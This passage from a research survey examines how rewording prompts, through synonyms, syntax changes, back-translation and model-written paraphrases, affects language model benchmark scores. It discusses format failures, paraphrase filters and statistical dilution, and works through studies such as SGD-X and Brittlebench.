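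Some of the changes in answers may be reasonable. One question asks whether higher education should be free for students, and one of its paraphrases asks whether it would be *fair* to make university accessible without financial burden. A person could consistently answer no to the first and yes to the second.

### Failures of knowledge and failures of format

A model can know the answer and still score zero because a grading program can't read its reply. The score is a product of two probabilities:

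P(scored correct) = P(readable) × P(correct | readable)

In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) tested four equivalent wordings of the same instructions on eight open models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters, running each wording three times. The models had to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and reply in JSON, a structured text format that software can read, with the category, a supporting quotation and three key phrases.

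This table shows how often the output met every requirement.

| Model | Original instructions | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% | 0.7% | 58.0% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51.0% | 8.8% | 15.2% | 44.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.2% | 43.5% | 42.4% | 40.8% |
| Falcon3-7B | 34.8% | 46.8% | 41.4% | 43.4% |

With the first paraphrase, Qwen2.5-7B almost never produced valid output, but it chose the same category as before for 94.1% of the news items, so its accuracy at sorting news can have changed by at most 5.9 points. In one example, it correctly labeled a story as sports but left out the brackets around the list of key phrases, so a program that needed valid JSON would have rejected the reply.

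When Maiti and Chowdhury repeated the original instructions, Qwen2.5-7B chose the same category in all three runs for 97.7% of items, so chance variation doesn't explain this collapse. But the study used the same three paraphrases for all 4,000 items, so it covers many news stories and only three rewordings. No paraphrase was worst for every model. The second restored Qwen2.5-7B's output but lowered Llama-3-8B's.

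Olmo-3-7B was the exception because its categories also changed, matching those from the original instructions for only 20% to 35% of items.

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, describe a related failure in which a model that should reply with a single label starts writing conversational prose. They tested five compact models from 2025 on 150 queries, each with five variants. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, about 22% of the replies to the variants contained the correct label, and Liu and Meng report that the other 78% fell outside the allowed answers. Task type predicted this failure better than model choice did.

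An exact-match grader would mark all of those replies wrong, including any that answer correctly in other words. The failure matters for software that needs a label, but much less for a person reading the reply. If a variant leaves out the instruction to reply with only a label, a conversational answer is reasonable.

The effect of unreadable answers on a result depends on how the test is designed. Alkaeed and colleagues compared only the probabilities that a model gave to the five answer letters, so every answer was readable, and the changes they found were cases where the model chose a different letter. In the ARC tests, the drop includes both unreadable answers and wrong choices.

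### Why the drops can't be averaged

| Study | Task | Models | Rewording | Drop in points | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and Ng, ordinary set | Reading, 1,062 questions | BERT and two older systems | Neural network, checked by people | 2.0–3.3 (F1) | – |
| Gan and Ng, misleading set | Reading, 56 questions | Same | By hand | 26.1–43.3 (F1) | – |
| Verma and colleagues | Entailment, 1,126 pairs | Five, including RoBERTa and GPT-3 | Paraphrasing model, checked by people | At most 1.8 | 8–17% of predictions |
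| Lunardi and colleagues | Six multiple-choice tests | 34, mostly open | GPT-4o mini, five per question | Roughly 1–5 on average | 15–30% of questions |
| Navarro Carranza | Science, 599 questions | Two with 7 billion parameters | The other model, one per question | 6–10 | – |
| Thakur and colleagues | Math and MMLU, 1,500 problems | Eight open | Mistral Large, about 20 per problem | – | 45.9% of problems lost and 28.8% gained in some wording |
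| Alkaeed and colleagues | Clinical, 200 questions | 16 small open | GPT-4o-mini, up to ten per question | – | 7–17% of rewordings |
| Alhetelah and Ahmad | Opinion, 200 questions | Five | GPT-4o-mini, five per question | No gold answer | 9–10% of answers for the best three |
| Maiti and Chowdhury | News labels in JSON, 4,000 items | Eight small open | Three versions of the instructions | Valid output: from a 50-point drop to a 12-point gain | 4–17% of labels, except Olmo |
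| Liu and Meng | Four task types, 150 queries | Five compact | Five variants per query | – | 78% of fixed-answer replies left the allowed set |

In the last column, some figures are shares of rewordings and others are shares of questions. The shares of questions rise with the number of wordings per question.

Even two drops in accuracy may not be comparable, because tests differ in how many questions a model can get right by guessing. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share s of the questions and guesses the rest, with a probability g of guessing correctly. Its accuracy is

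A = s + (1 − s) · g

so a fall in accuracy of ΔA corresponds to a fall in s of ΔA / (1 − g). A ten-point drop then means losing 10% of all questions when the model has to write out its answer, about 13% with four options, and 20% with two. The same drop is twice as serious on an entailment test as on an open-ended one.

The tests also differ in how much their paraphrases change the wording and how carefully those paraphrases were checked, so an average over the table would mostly reflect which studies it includes.

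Newer models have overtaken every model in the table. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3 are of historical interest, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families are also well behind the best models of late 2026. Most of the others are small open models that were never at the frontier.

Results on stronger models are scarce. *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) reports that, on paraphrased questions about geographic data, GPT-5.5 scored 77, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 74 and GPT-4o scored 68. These scores cover only the reworded questions, so they don't show how much the models lost. Claude Opus 4.7 also wrote the paraphrases, which may have given it an advantage.

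## Does a heavier rewording cost more than a light one?

A heavier rewording often lowers performance more than a light one, but not reliably. When researchers reword the same material to increasing degrees, performance usually falls further on the heavier versions. When they compare different kinds of change, such as new words and a new word order, they disagree about which does more harm. In some tests, replacing a single noun ruins a result that holds up under much larger edits.

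### What a fair test needs

A fair test of whether heavier rewording lowers performance more would give the same models the same items at several levels of rewording, for example with 10%, 40% and 80% of the words changed. Comparing one study's light paraphrases with another study's heavy ones won't answer the question, since the models and items may also differ. The test needs at least three levels to show that the drop in performance grows steadily with the amount of change, because two levels can only show that one set of paraphrases lowers performance more than another.

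The checks on meaning must also be equally strict at every level of rewording. Suppose a model gets 80% of the items right however they are worded, but 2% of the light paraphrases and 10% of the heavy ones no longer match the gold answer. If the model's answers to all the faulty items are marked wrong, it scores 78.4% on the light set and 72% on the heavy set. The faulty paraphrases then account for the entire 6.4-point gap.

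Strict checks can bias the comparison, because they reject more heavy paraphrases than light ones and the items with an accepted heavy paraphrase may be easier. The comparison should therefore include only items with an accepted paraphrase at every level.

Levels of rewording should differ in how much the wording changes, not in how hard the request is to understand. The light, medium and heavy levels in ToolRobustBench don't meet this condition, and neither does the contrast between plain and indirect requests to email assistants.

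No study seems to meet all these conditions. The closest older test is SGD-X.

### Five versions of the same service descriptions

*SGD-X* (Lee, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) reworded the service descriptions that systems read in the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset but left the conversations unchanged. It therefore tests how systems handle differences in how developers document a service rather than in how users speak. This is still relevant to tool-using assistants, which also read descriptions to decide which function to call.

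More than 400 crowdworkers wrote the new versions. Those renaming a slot or an intent usually saw only its description, and those rewriting a description usually saw only the name, so they had little to copy. The researchers vetted the results, kept five for each name and description, and sorted them by distance from the original. The nearest make up variant v1 and the farthest make up v5. In v5, "payment method" became "money withdrawal source". With that name, one system recorded "app balance" instead of "credit card" when a user asked to pay by Visa.

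Lee and colleagues tested two dialogue state trackers, SGP-DST and T5DST, built on the early language models BERT and T5 respectively. Averaged over the five variants, joint goal accuracy fell from 60.5% to 49.9% for SGP-DST, a relative drop of 18%, and from 72.6% to 64.0% for T5DST, a relative drop of 12%. The loss tended to grow with the variant number, and the worst variants caused relative drops of 28% for SGP-DST and 19% for T5DST.

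*Description-Driven Task-Oriented Dialog Modeling* (2022) gives separate scores for each variant. Its tracker, D3ST, has a Large version with 770 million parameters and an XXL version with 11 billion. The Jaccard distances and classifier entailment scores in the table come from *More Robust Schema-Guided Dialogue State Tracking via Tree-Based Paraphrase Ranking* (Coca, Tseng and colleagues, 2023).

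| Descriptions | Word distance | Entailment score | D3ST Large | D3ST XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | – | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| v1 | 0.56 | 89.7 | 79.9% | 85.5% |
| v2 | 0.66 | 88.0 | 79.4% | 85.1% |
| v3 | 0.71 | 88.4 | 76.5% | 73.9% |
| v4 | 0.78 | 86.8 | 71.9% | 75.5% |
| v5 | 0.86 | 87.5 | 69.1% | 68.9% |

The Large model's score falls at every step, for a total loss of 10.9 points by v5. The XXL model loses 17.5 points by v5 but does slightly better on v4 than on v3. Both lose very little on v1 and v2, although even v1 is not a light rewording. Its distance is 0.56, compared with 0.17 for the version of the dinner request that began "Reserve a table". D3ST therefore tolerated a good deal of rewording before its accuracy fell much, and SGD-X has no light level to compare with the heavy ones.

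Loss of meaning probably doesn't explain the pattern. The entailment score falls by only 2.2 points between v1 and v5, while the word distance rises by half. The descriptions aren't strict equivalents, because Lee and colleagues required only that each one fit its slot or intent. They accepted "SearchByLocation" in place of "FindHomeByArea" because the service deals only with homes. But the v1 descriptions are already this loose, and D3ST lost less than a point on them.

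The individual steps are less certain than the overall trend. Each variant contains one description per slot, and the test set covers just 21 services, so a single unlucky description can affect many dialogues. The D3ST experiments give a rough gauge of this noise. In one condition, the researchers trained and tested the system with scrambled letters in place of the descriptions. Distance from the original should hardly matter there, yet the XXL model's accuracy ranged from 58.1% on v4 to 72.9% on v3. A system trained on scrambled letters is probably less stable than one trained on real descriptions, so this range may exaggerate the noise. But when D3ST received only the short names of slots and intents, both model sizes again did worst on v4, not v5.

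The size of the loss also depends on how the system was trained. When Coca and colleagues trained a simplified T5DST for fewer steps, its accuracy fell from 70.0% on the original descriptions to 50.4% on the variants, more than twice the drop that Lee and colleagues found. SGP-DST lost more on services from its training data (a relative 24%) than on new ones (14%), which suggests that it had partly memorized the wording it was trained on.

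SGD-X's second measure, schema sensitivity, divides the standard deviation of each turn's score across the five variants by the mean, then averages the results over all turns. It shows how much a system's results fluctuate, but it can't show whether heavier variants lower the score more because it treats all five alike.

### Synonyms and syntax in 23 models

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of change on newer models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 235B, though these are now well behind the best systems. The study used MMLU, 1,000 questions from SQuAD, and AMEGA, in which models write answers about 20 clinical cases, each worth up to 50 points.

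For the first kind of change, a language model replaced words with synonyms throughout each item. For the second, it used syntactic rules to rewrite only the main clause.

| Test | Average loss from synonyms | Average loss from syntax | Correlation of model size with loss from synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.72 | 1.64 | 0.84 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 3.38 | 2.72 | −0.47 |
| AMEGA (points out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 | −0.67 |

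On MMLU, substituting synonyms lowered scores nearly five times as much as changing the syntax. The gap was much smaller on SQuAD, where changing the syntax lowered scores more for four of the five Gemma 3 models. This difference may be partly because the program reworded MMLU's answer options, changing "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities" in one item, but had to leave the answer in each SQuAD passage untouched.

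Which of the two changes is heavier depends on whether we count new vocabulary or word edits. The hierarchy-of-needs item asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others. Counting the answer options, the synonym version replaces 10 of its 29 words, a word change rate of 0.34. The syntactic version keeps nearly all the vocabulary but turns both sentences passive, which takes 14 word edits in a text of 33 words, a rate of 0.42.

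Other items may have changed much less, because the syntactic rules apply only to certain sentences. Kostić and colleagues don't report an average distance for either method, so the two losses on MMLU come from unequal and unknown amounts of change.

These results suggest that which words change may matter more than how many, so rewordings can't be ranked on the single scale assumed by the claim that more change means more loss. A passive sentence about Maslow still contains "motives", "survival" and "hierarchy", the words most likely to help a model recall what it learned about the subject in training. Rewording with synonyms removes those words.

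Larger models lost more on MMLU, which Kostić and colleagues interpret as a sign that scale doesn't bring robustness. But the weakest models had little to lose. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, about what guessing would give, and lost only 0.9 points. With the same allowance for guessing as in the previous section, the share of its known answers that a model loses is

share lost = ΔA / (A − g)

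where A is its original accuracy, ΔA its drop and g its chance of guessing correctly. With g = 0.25, this comes to 16% for both GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen 3 235B, compared with 21% for Llama 3.2 3B and 24% for Qwen 3 4B. On this measure, larger models were generally the sturdier ones on MMLU as well as on the other two tests.

Model rankings can change even when the average score falls only slightly. On SQuAD, syntactic changes lowered scores less than synonyms did but changed the rankings more, with a Kendall's tau between the original and new rankings of 0.87, compared with 0.93 for synonyms. On MMLU, the rankings hardly changed in either case.

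### The opposite order in older systems

A semantic parser translates a sentence into a formal query, for example to look up a fact in a database. Huang, Li and colleagues tested three parsers in *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers* (2021), using questions about jobs, US geography and flights. They altered the questions in six ways, four of them at the level of single words.

The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under four of these changes, calculated from the published scores and averaged over the three parsers. A function word is a small grammatical word such as "in" or "of".

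| Change | Jobs | Geography | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a function word | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| Replacing content words | 1.1 | 19.2 | 17.8 |
| Back-translation | 36.8 | 37.4 | 21.9 |
| Reordering | 36.4 | 51.5 | 32.7 |

(One of the geography scores for back-translation looks like a copying error. Correcting it would reduce the 37.4 to about 35 or less.)

Changes to the whole sentence lowered the parsers' accuracy far more than changes to single words, and reordering, which adds no new vocabulary, lowered it the most on two of the three datasets. Kostić and colleagues found the opposite. The parsers were trained on only 500 to 4,434 sentences per dataset, so an unusual word order may have been new to them, whereas a large language model's training data contains most constructions many times. Some of the reorderings were also awkward, such as "the largest population is in what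 state". Scoring was also strict, because the output had to match the gold query exactly.

Huang and colleagues applied nearly the same standard of meaning to the heavier changes. They kept each of these rewordings if at least two of three crowdworkers said it meant the same as the original. This left 83% of the content-word substitutions and 82% of the back-translations, but only 61% of the reorderings. The surviving questions differed between methods. On geography, the parsers scored 90% to 94% on the original versions of the questions kept for reordering, compared with 85% to 87% on the original versions of those kept for back-translation. The reorderings therefore seem to have come from easier questions, but the parsers' scores still fell more on them.

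### Small edits with large effects

Sadanandan and Behzadan studied models that answer yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. In *PSF-Med* (2026), they report that synonyms such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax" changed the answer 6% to 8% of the time, and new syntax 10% to 15%. A third group of paraphrases, which reframed how the question asks about the presence of a condition, changed it 25% to 35% of the time. One example turns "Is there X?" into "Is there any sign of X?" This adds three words and removes none, so by most word-based measures it is a light rewording. (Some of these changed answers may be reasonable, since "any sign of" could set a lower bar.)

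The same language model checked the paraphrases in all three groups by the same rules. A paraphrase's embedding similarity to the original poorly predicted whether the answer would change, with a correlation of −0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

Replacing a short phrase in an instruction can have almost no effect or cause almost total failure. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) tested a robot controlled by a model that takes a camera image and a written instruction. The researchers replaced the object's name in the instruction with a synonym. When the synonym shared at least one token (a word or piece of a word) with the name used in training, the robot completed 432 of 450 attempts. When it shared none, the robot completed one of 50. In another set of tasks, a version of the same controller followed synonyms for the destination in 248 of 250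 attempts.

### Light and heavy instructions for the same robot

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) directly compared light and heavy rewording in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*. They tested OpenVLA, a robot controller built from the language model Llama 2, on ten simulated tasks. With its exact training instructions, it succeeded in 85.6% of 250 attempts. From the same starting positions, word substitutions lowered its success rate by 14.8 percentage points, and structural rewrites by 48.0 points.

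OpenVLA is an extreme case, because this version had been trained on only ten instructions, one fixed sentence per task. After further training on reworded instructions, it lost at most 2.4 points on either type of paraphrase, which suggests that the heavy rewrites had been difficult mainly because they were unfamiliar.

Li and colleagues also compared 210 individual paraphrases. OpenVLA's performance fell less on those closer to the training instruction, with a rank correlation of 0.36 for surface similarity and 0.47 for embedding similarity. The relation was weak for a stronger controller, OpenVLA-OFT, and absent for another, π0.5. One of the researchers judged that 32% of the tested paraphrases changed the task, although an automatic judge had approved them. These judgments didn't correlate with the size of the drop, so changed meaning doesn't seem to explain why performance fell more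 on the more distant paraphrases.

Even here, the drop depends on which words are changed. The controller OpenVLA-OFT lost 10.4 points on one set of tasks with rewordings by Li and colleagues, which kept every reference to an object. It lost about 33 points on LIBERO-Para, a related benchmark that also renames objects.

### How far the relation holds

In the broadest study of this question, Wahle and colleagues found no sign that heavier rewording affects performance more than light rewording. They tested five models on 120 tasks with reworded instructions and compared performance with three measures of change: the difference in length, the movement of shared words and the proportion of new vocabulary. All the correlations were close to zero. Many rewordings improved performance, with a median gain of 1.16% and a median loss of 0.87%.

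This is good evidence against a general rule but weaker evidence about heavy rewording. Each rewording applied only one type of change, so most were probably fairly light. The prompts also included three to six worked examples, so a model could infer the task even if the instruction was hard to follow.

LAUG's dialogue tests are also inconclusive, because two of the five systems lost more performance on its word-level edits than on its much heavier paraphrases.

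The evidence that heavier rewording causes larger drops is therefore strongest for reworded service descriptions and for a robot controller that had learned one sentence per task. Both involve systems trained on a narrow range of wording. The results for synonyms, syntax and framing show that the kind of change matters, but they don't compare those kinds on a common scale. For ordinary questions and requests to current general-purpose models, there still seems to be no decisive test, which would reword the same items at three or more measured distances from the original, with equally strict checks on meaning at each distance.

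## Why can back-translation and other automatic paraphrases understate the drop?

Automatic paraphrases can understate the drop because many of them barely change the wording. This is especially common with back-translation, because a good translation system tends to return something close to the original sentence. Checks that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning can then remove the most heavily reworded examples, and a language model that writes paraphrases may also make the questions easier. But translation errors increase the measured drop, and some systems have lost a lot of accuracy on back-translated inputs.

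### Near-copies dilute the drop

DSTC 11, a competition for dialogue researchers, included a track on programs that score chatbots' replies. One task tested whether their scores still agreed with human ratings after the English sentences were reworded. The organizers made back-translations with commercial services from Microsoft and Tencent, and paraphrases with a separate model. Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* that they preferred the paraphrases because translation had become so good that back-translations were often too similar to the original, or identical to it.

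Frank and Afli (2026), in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, had the language model Gemma 3 27B rewrite texts in eight ways, including back-translation, to test embedding models. Of the back-translations, 5.51% were identical to the input, compared with 0.75% of all rewrites. If each method produced the same number of texts, back-translation accounts for about nine in ten of the exact copies.

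Back-translation also changed the ranking of the embedding models least. On English datasets, Kendall's tau between the original and new rankings was 0.80 for back-translation, 0.71 for free paraphrase and 0.67 for a change of style. Human raters gave back-translations and paraphrases almost the same average quality score (4.10 and 4.07 out of 5), so a greater loss of meaning probably doesn't explain why paraphrases changed the ranking more.

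Unchanged items lower the measured drop in a predictable way. Let u be the share of paraphrases that are effectively unchanged, and d the drop on the rest. The unchanged items contribute no drop, so

measured drop = (1 − u) · d

If 40% of the paraphrases are unchanged or nearly unchanged and cause no drop, and the rest cause a 10-point drop, the measured drop is 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. Exact copies alone, at the 5.51% rate above, would only reduce a 10-point drop to about 9.4 points, so a large understatement also requires many near-copies. Near-copies can cause small losses too. If performance fell by one point on that 40%, the measured drop would be 6.4 points.

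Dilution also makes a real drop harder to detect. Suppose a study without copies would find 15 losses and 5 recoveries. Its McNemar statistic would be 5.0, above the 3.84 needed for significance. If 40% of the paraphrases are copies, the expected counts fall to 9 and 3, and the statistic falls to 3.0, which is below the threshold.

Researchers who know u, the share of items that come back unchanged, can divide the measured drop by 1 − u, but the result applies only to the items whose wording changed. Short, simple sentences seem more likely to come back unchanged, and a model may handle those well in any wording. Discarding near-copies before the test, as Faghih and colleagues did with their limit on word overlap, is safer.

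### The choice of bridge language

How far a back-translation moves from the original depends partly on the bridge language. In *Grounding Description-Driven Dialogue State Trackers with Knowledge-Seeking Turns*, Coca, Tseng and colleagues (2023) used Google Translate to back-translate the service descriptions in the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset. They first used Chinese, Japanese and Korean, then added French and Russian. The table shows each set's BLEU score against the originals, where a higher score means closer wording.

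| Bridge languages | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 36.4 | 26.0 | 18.9 | – | – |
| The same, plus French and Russian | 51.3 | 37.2 | 29.5 | 23.4 | 18.2 |

When French and Russian were added as bridge languages, the closest set of descriptions became much closer to the originals, while the most distant set hardly changed. Coca and colleagues attribute this to languages such as French, for which translation systems have plenty of training data. The descriptions were meant as extra training data for the tracker, and the French and Russian ones didn't help. Its joint goal accuracy on human-written descriptions was 62.2% with three bridge languages and 61.0% with five.

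Other studies also found differences between bridge languages. In *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems*, back-translation through Czech produced more varied verbs than through Spanish, perhaps because Czech is less like English. Falk, Eichel and Piccirilli (2023), in *NAP at SemEval-2023 Task 3*, back-translated news paragraphs in six languages and found that BLEU varied greatly with the bridge language. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) reports the embedding similarity between English prompts and GPT-4's back-translations of them. The median was 0.995 through Nigerian Pidgin, which takes most of its vocabulary from English, and 0.917 through Swahili. These figures measure closeness in meaning, so the lower one could reflect translation errors as well as new wording.

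Back-translation through languages more distant from English causes more errors. Going through Japanese turned "Station where the bus is leaving from" into "Bus departure/arrival station", and "Station where the bus is going to" into "bus station". A system reading these descriptions could no longer tell the origin from the destination. A test builder therefore has to choose between a bridge language that changes little and one that is more likely to damage the meaning.

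Studies of the same dialogue task provide some evidence that back-translation understates the effect of human rewording. Coca and colleagues report that Cao and Zhang found little loss when they back-translated the descriptions (*A Comparative Study on Schema-Guided Dialogue State Tracking*, 2021). Lee and colleagues found relative losses of 12% and 18% when people rewrote the descriptions. Coca and colleagues conclude that back-translation is a weak proxy for human variation. This is plausible, but the two studies tested different systems, and the human descriptions were also looser in meaning.

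### Filters that remove heavy rewordings

Automatic checks that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning can bias a test toward light paraphrases. Coca and colleagues used a classifier to estimate how far each set of descriptions entailed the originals. The back-translated sets scored 95.9 to 97.5, while the human-written sets scored 86.8 to 89.7. A filter with a cut-off of 95 would keep a typical back-translation but reject a typical human rewrite, even one from the set closest to the original wording.

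Lowering the cut-off doesn't fully solve the problem, because the classifier can give similar scores to descriptions people wrote with care and ones altered at random. The researchers also used a program to randomly replace, insert and delete words in descriptions. The most heavily edited of these sets scored 86.4, almost the same as the lowest-scoring human set.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of the paraphrases are light and cause a 2-point drop, half are heavy and cause a 10-point drop, and all of them preserve the meaning. The true average drop is 6 points. If a filter passes 95% of the light paraphrases but only half of the heavy ones, the measured drop is

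(0.95 · 2 + 0.50 · 10) / (0.95 + 0.50) = 4.8 points

A strict cut-off on embedding similarity would also reject many good rewrites. Frank and Afli compared human ratings of quality with how far each rewrite had moved in embedding space. For most methods the correlation was only about −0.20, because embeddings often moved a long way even when raters considered the rewrite faithful. For back-translation it was −0.47, a stronger correlation that they link to the method's many exact copies.

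One remedy is to choose paraphrases for different wording as well as faithfulness to the original. In a separate paper on service descriptions, Coca and colleagues rank candidate paraphrases on both, so a near-copy no longer ranks first just because it preserves the meaning.

### What an average hides

Even when a test includes difficult wordings, the average score may stay close to the original. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested seven older models. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each user request, and the researchers checked and corrected them by hand. The wordings differed substantially, and turning one into another took, on average, word edits equal to 72% of their length. A version of GPT-4 then estimated the probability that the tested model's reply was better than GPT-4's own, so a score of 50 means the two were equally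 good.

| Model | Original | Average | Worst wording | Best wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 32.2 | 29.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 29.6 | 31.0 | 8.7 | 62.4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 17.5 | 20.0 | 5.4 | 39.9 |

Llama-2-70B-chat's average score was only 3 points below its score on the original wording, but its score on the worst wording was almost 23 points below. The other two models scored slightly higher on average than on the original wording, but they still scored very low on the worst wording.

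The worst-wording score takes the lowest of the eleven results for each request and then averages over requests. Like strict accuracy, it falls as researchers add wordings, and chance can lower it as well as bad wording. The lowest of eleven random draws from a bell curve is typically about 1.6 standard deviations below the mean. With Llama-2-70B-chat's reported standard deviation of 15.6, that would be 25 points, more than the actual gap of 20 between its average and worst scores. The large gap is therefore expected from picking the lowest score, and it doesn't show how much of the variation came from the wording rather than from randomness in the replies or the grading.

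Models also rarely agreed on which wording was worst. The two Gemma models had the same worst wording for 13% of requests, and the three Llama models for 2%. If each model's worst wording were random, these figures would be about 9% and 1%. Test builders therefore can't assemble one set of wordings that is hardest for every model.

### Model-written paraphrases in Brittlebench

Brittlebench compares paraphrasing with other changes to the same questions. Romanou and colleagues tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA. GPT-4o paraphrased each question in three ways, changing its vocabulary, changing its syntax, or rewording it freely. Word-level edits added typos or stray spaces, split or merged words, or deleted common function words.

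The table shows the drop in average accuracy, in points. Negative numbers are gains. The word-level column shows the drop from the most damaging of the six edits.

| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level edits | New vocabulary | New syntax | Free paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.49 | 0.08 | 0.38 | −0.07 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.32 | 4.83 | 5.66 | 4.55 |
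| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 7.54 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5% | 8.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7% | 9.27 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.49 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.08 | −1.92 | −2.37 | −2.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.42 | −2.73 | −1.78 | −3.23 |

Claude Opus 4.5 lost at most 0.38 points on paraphrases but 6.49 points when stray spaces broke up the text. Most of the open models also lost about a point or less on paraphrases, and the two Llama 3.1 models improved. The exception is GPT-5, which lost 5.66 points on the syntactic paraphrases. (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both date from 2025, and newer models have overtaken them.)

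GPT-5's 5.66-point drop is hard to interpret. Its 95% interval runs from 0.69 to 12.35 points because the result varied so much between the six benchmarks. Nearly every edit within the question also lowered GPT-5's accuracy. Adding spaces around punctuation marks, which changes no words, lowered it by 3.68 points. Much of the drop may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to altered text rather than a specific difficulty with paraphrase.

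The comparison with word-level edits is also uneven, because the typo program had a 50% chance of selecting each word and then altered about half of its characters, which is far worse than most people's typing. Romanou and colleagues had three annotators rate the paraphrases, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. But the researchers don't report how much the paraphrases changed the original wording, so the small drops could come from light rewording.

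Most of the larger drops the paper highlights came from other changes. The biggest drop in the main results, 21.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B, came from putting quotation marks around the prompt. On a programming test, word-level edits cut Qwen 3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%, because models copied the broken words into their code and it no longer ran.

Across all types of change, differences between versions of the same question accounted for about half of the variance in correctness for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step only slightly reduced its average loss on three kinds of word-level edit, from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

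### Are the models robust, or are the questions easier?

Romanou and colleagues give two explanations for the small drops. Models may really be robust to this looser kind of change, or GPT-4o may make the questions easier, either by standardizing the language or because models do better on text that a model has written. Back-translation could also standardize a question. *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era* (2025) notes that translation models tend to favor common words, so an unusual word may come back as a familiar one.

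The two effects can cancel out. Let r be the loss from rewording alone and s the gain from clearer or more standard language. Then

measured drop = r − s

Claude Opus 4.5's drop of 0.38 points fits r = 0.38 and s = 0, but it fits r = 5.38 and s = 5 equally well.

The gains of the Llama 3.1 models may not be good evidence for the second explanation. Llama 3.1 70B gained about two points on the paraphrases without worked examples in the prompt, but lost 3.3 to 4.3 points with them. If the new wording simply made the questions easier, the model should have gained in both cases. The models also had to put their answers inside a special tag, so some of the gains may have come from the grading program being able to read more of the replies.

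An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by testing models on paraphrases written by people and by language models, with the two sets matched for distance from the original wording and given the same checks on meaning. If models are robust, their performance should fall little on either set. If model-written paraphrases understate the drop, performance should fall more on the human paraphrases, and the difference between the two drops estimates s.

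The researchers could then have GPT-4o rewrite the human paraphrases. The model can't restore details that a paraphrase left out, so if the score recovered, that would suggest the difficulty was in the wording. Having several models do the rewriting would also show whether each does best on its own text.

The ParaNLU study comes close to the first part of this experiment, but its human and model-written paraphrases weren't matched for distance from the original wording.

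### When automatic paraphrases cause large losses

Automatic paraphrases are not always harmless, as the drops that Navarro Carranza and Huang and colleagues found have already shown.

The lowest scores on back-translated inputs come from a test designed to find failures. In *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems*, researchers back-translated requests about alarms and the weather through Czech and Spanish. They took the five most likely outputs for each request instead of one, which added variety, and removed exact copies. They sampled only from paraphrases that had changed the system's predicted intent. Annotators relabeled these and discarded any that were meaningless or ambiguous.

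The system got the intent and every slot right on 87.1% of the original requests. On the selected back-translations, its accuracy was 28.4% and 34.2% for two Czech translation systems and 21.4% for Spanish. Some of the changes were tiny, such as "pause my current alarm" becoming "pausing my current alarm". Because the researchers chose the paraphrases by their effect on the system, these scores don't show how often back-translation causes errors.

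The researchers expected real failures to be rare among all the back-translations. Suppose 5% of them changed the predicted intent, with accuracy of about 28% on those and 87.1% on the rest, the same as on the original requests. The drop over the whole set would be 0.05 × (87.1 − 28), or about 3 points. The measured drop could therefore be about 3 points if the researchers include every back-translation, or about 60 if they include only those that changed the predicted intent.

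Translation errors can also make the drop look larger than it is. Falk and colleagues asked one volunteer per language whether paragraphs labeled for persuasion techniques, such as slogans and emotionally loaded language, still fit their labels after back-translation. Most did, but some didn't. If a translation replaces a loaded phrase with a neutral one, a system that no longer detects loaded language is right, but a test that uses the original label marks it wrong.

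Near-copies and translation errors can offset each other. Let e be the share of faulty paraphrases and A the original accuracy, and suppose the test marks every answer to a faulty item wrong. Then

measured drop = (1 − u − e) · d + e · A

Suppose the original accuracy in the earlier example, where 40% of the paraphrases are unchanged and the true drop is 10 points, is 80%. If no paraphrases are faulty, the measured drop is 6 points. If 5% are faulty, it is 0.55 × 10 + 0.05 × 80 = 9.5 points, which is close to the true drop even though 45% of the paraphrases are useless for the test. If 10% are faulty, it is 13 points.

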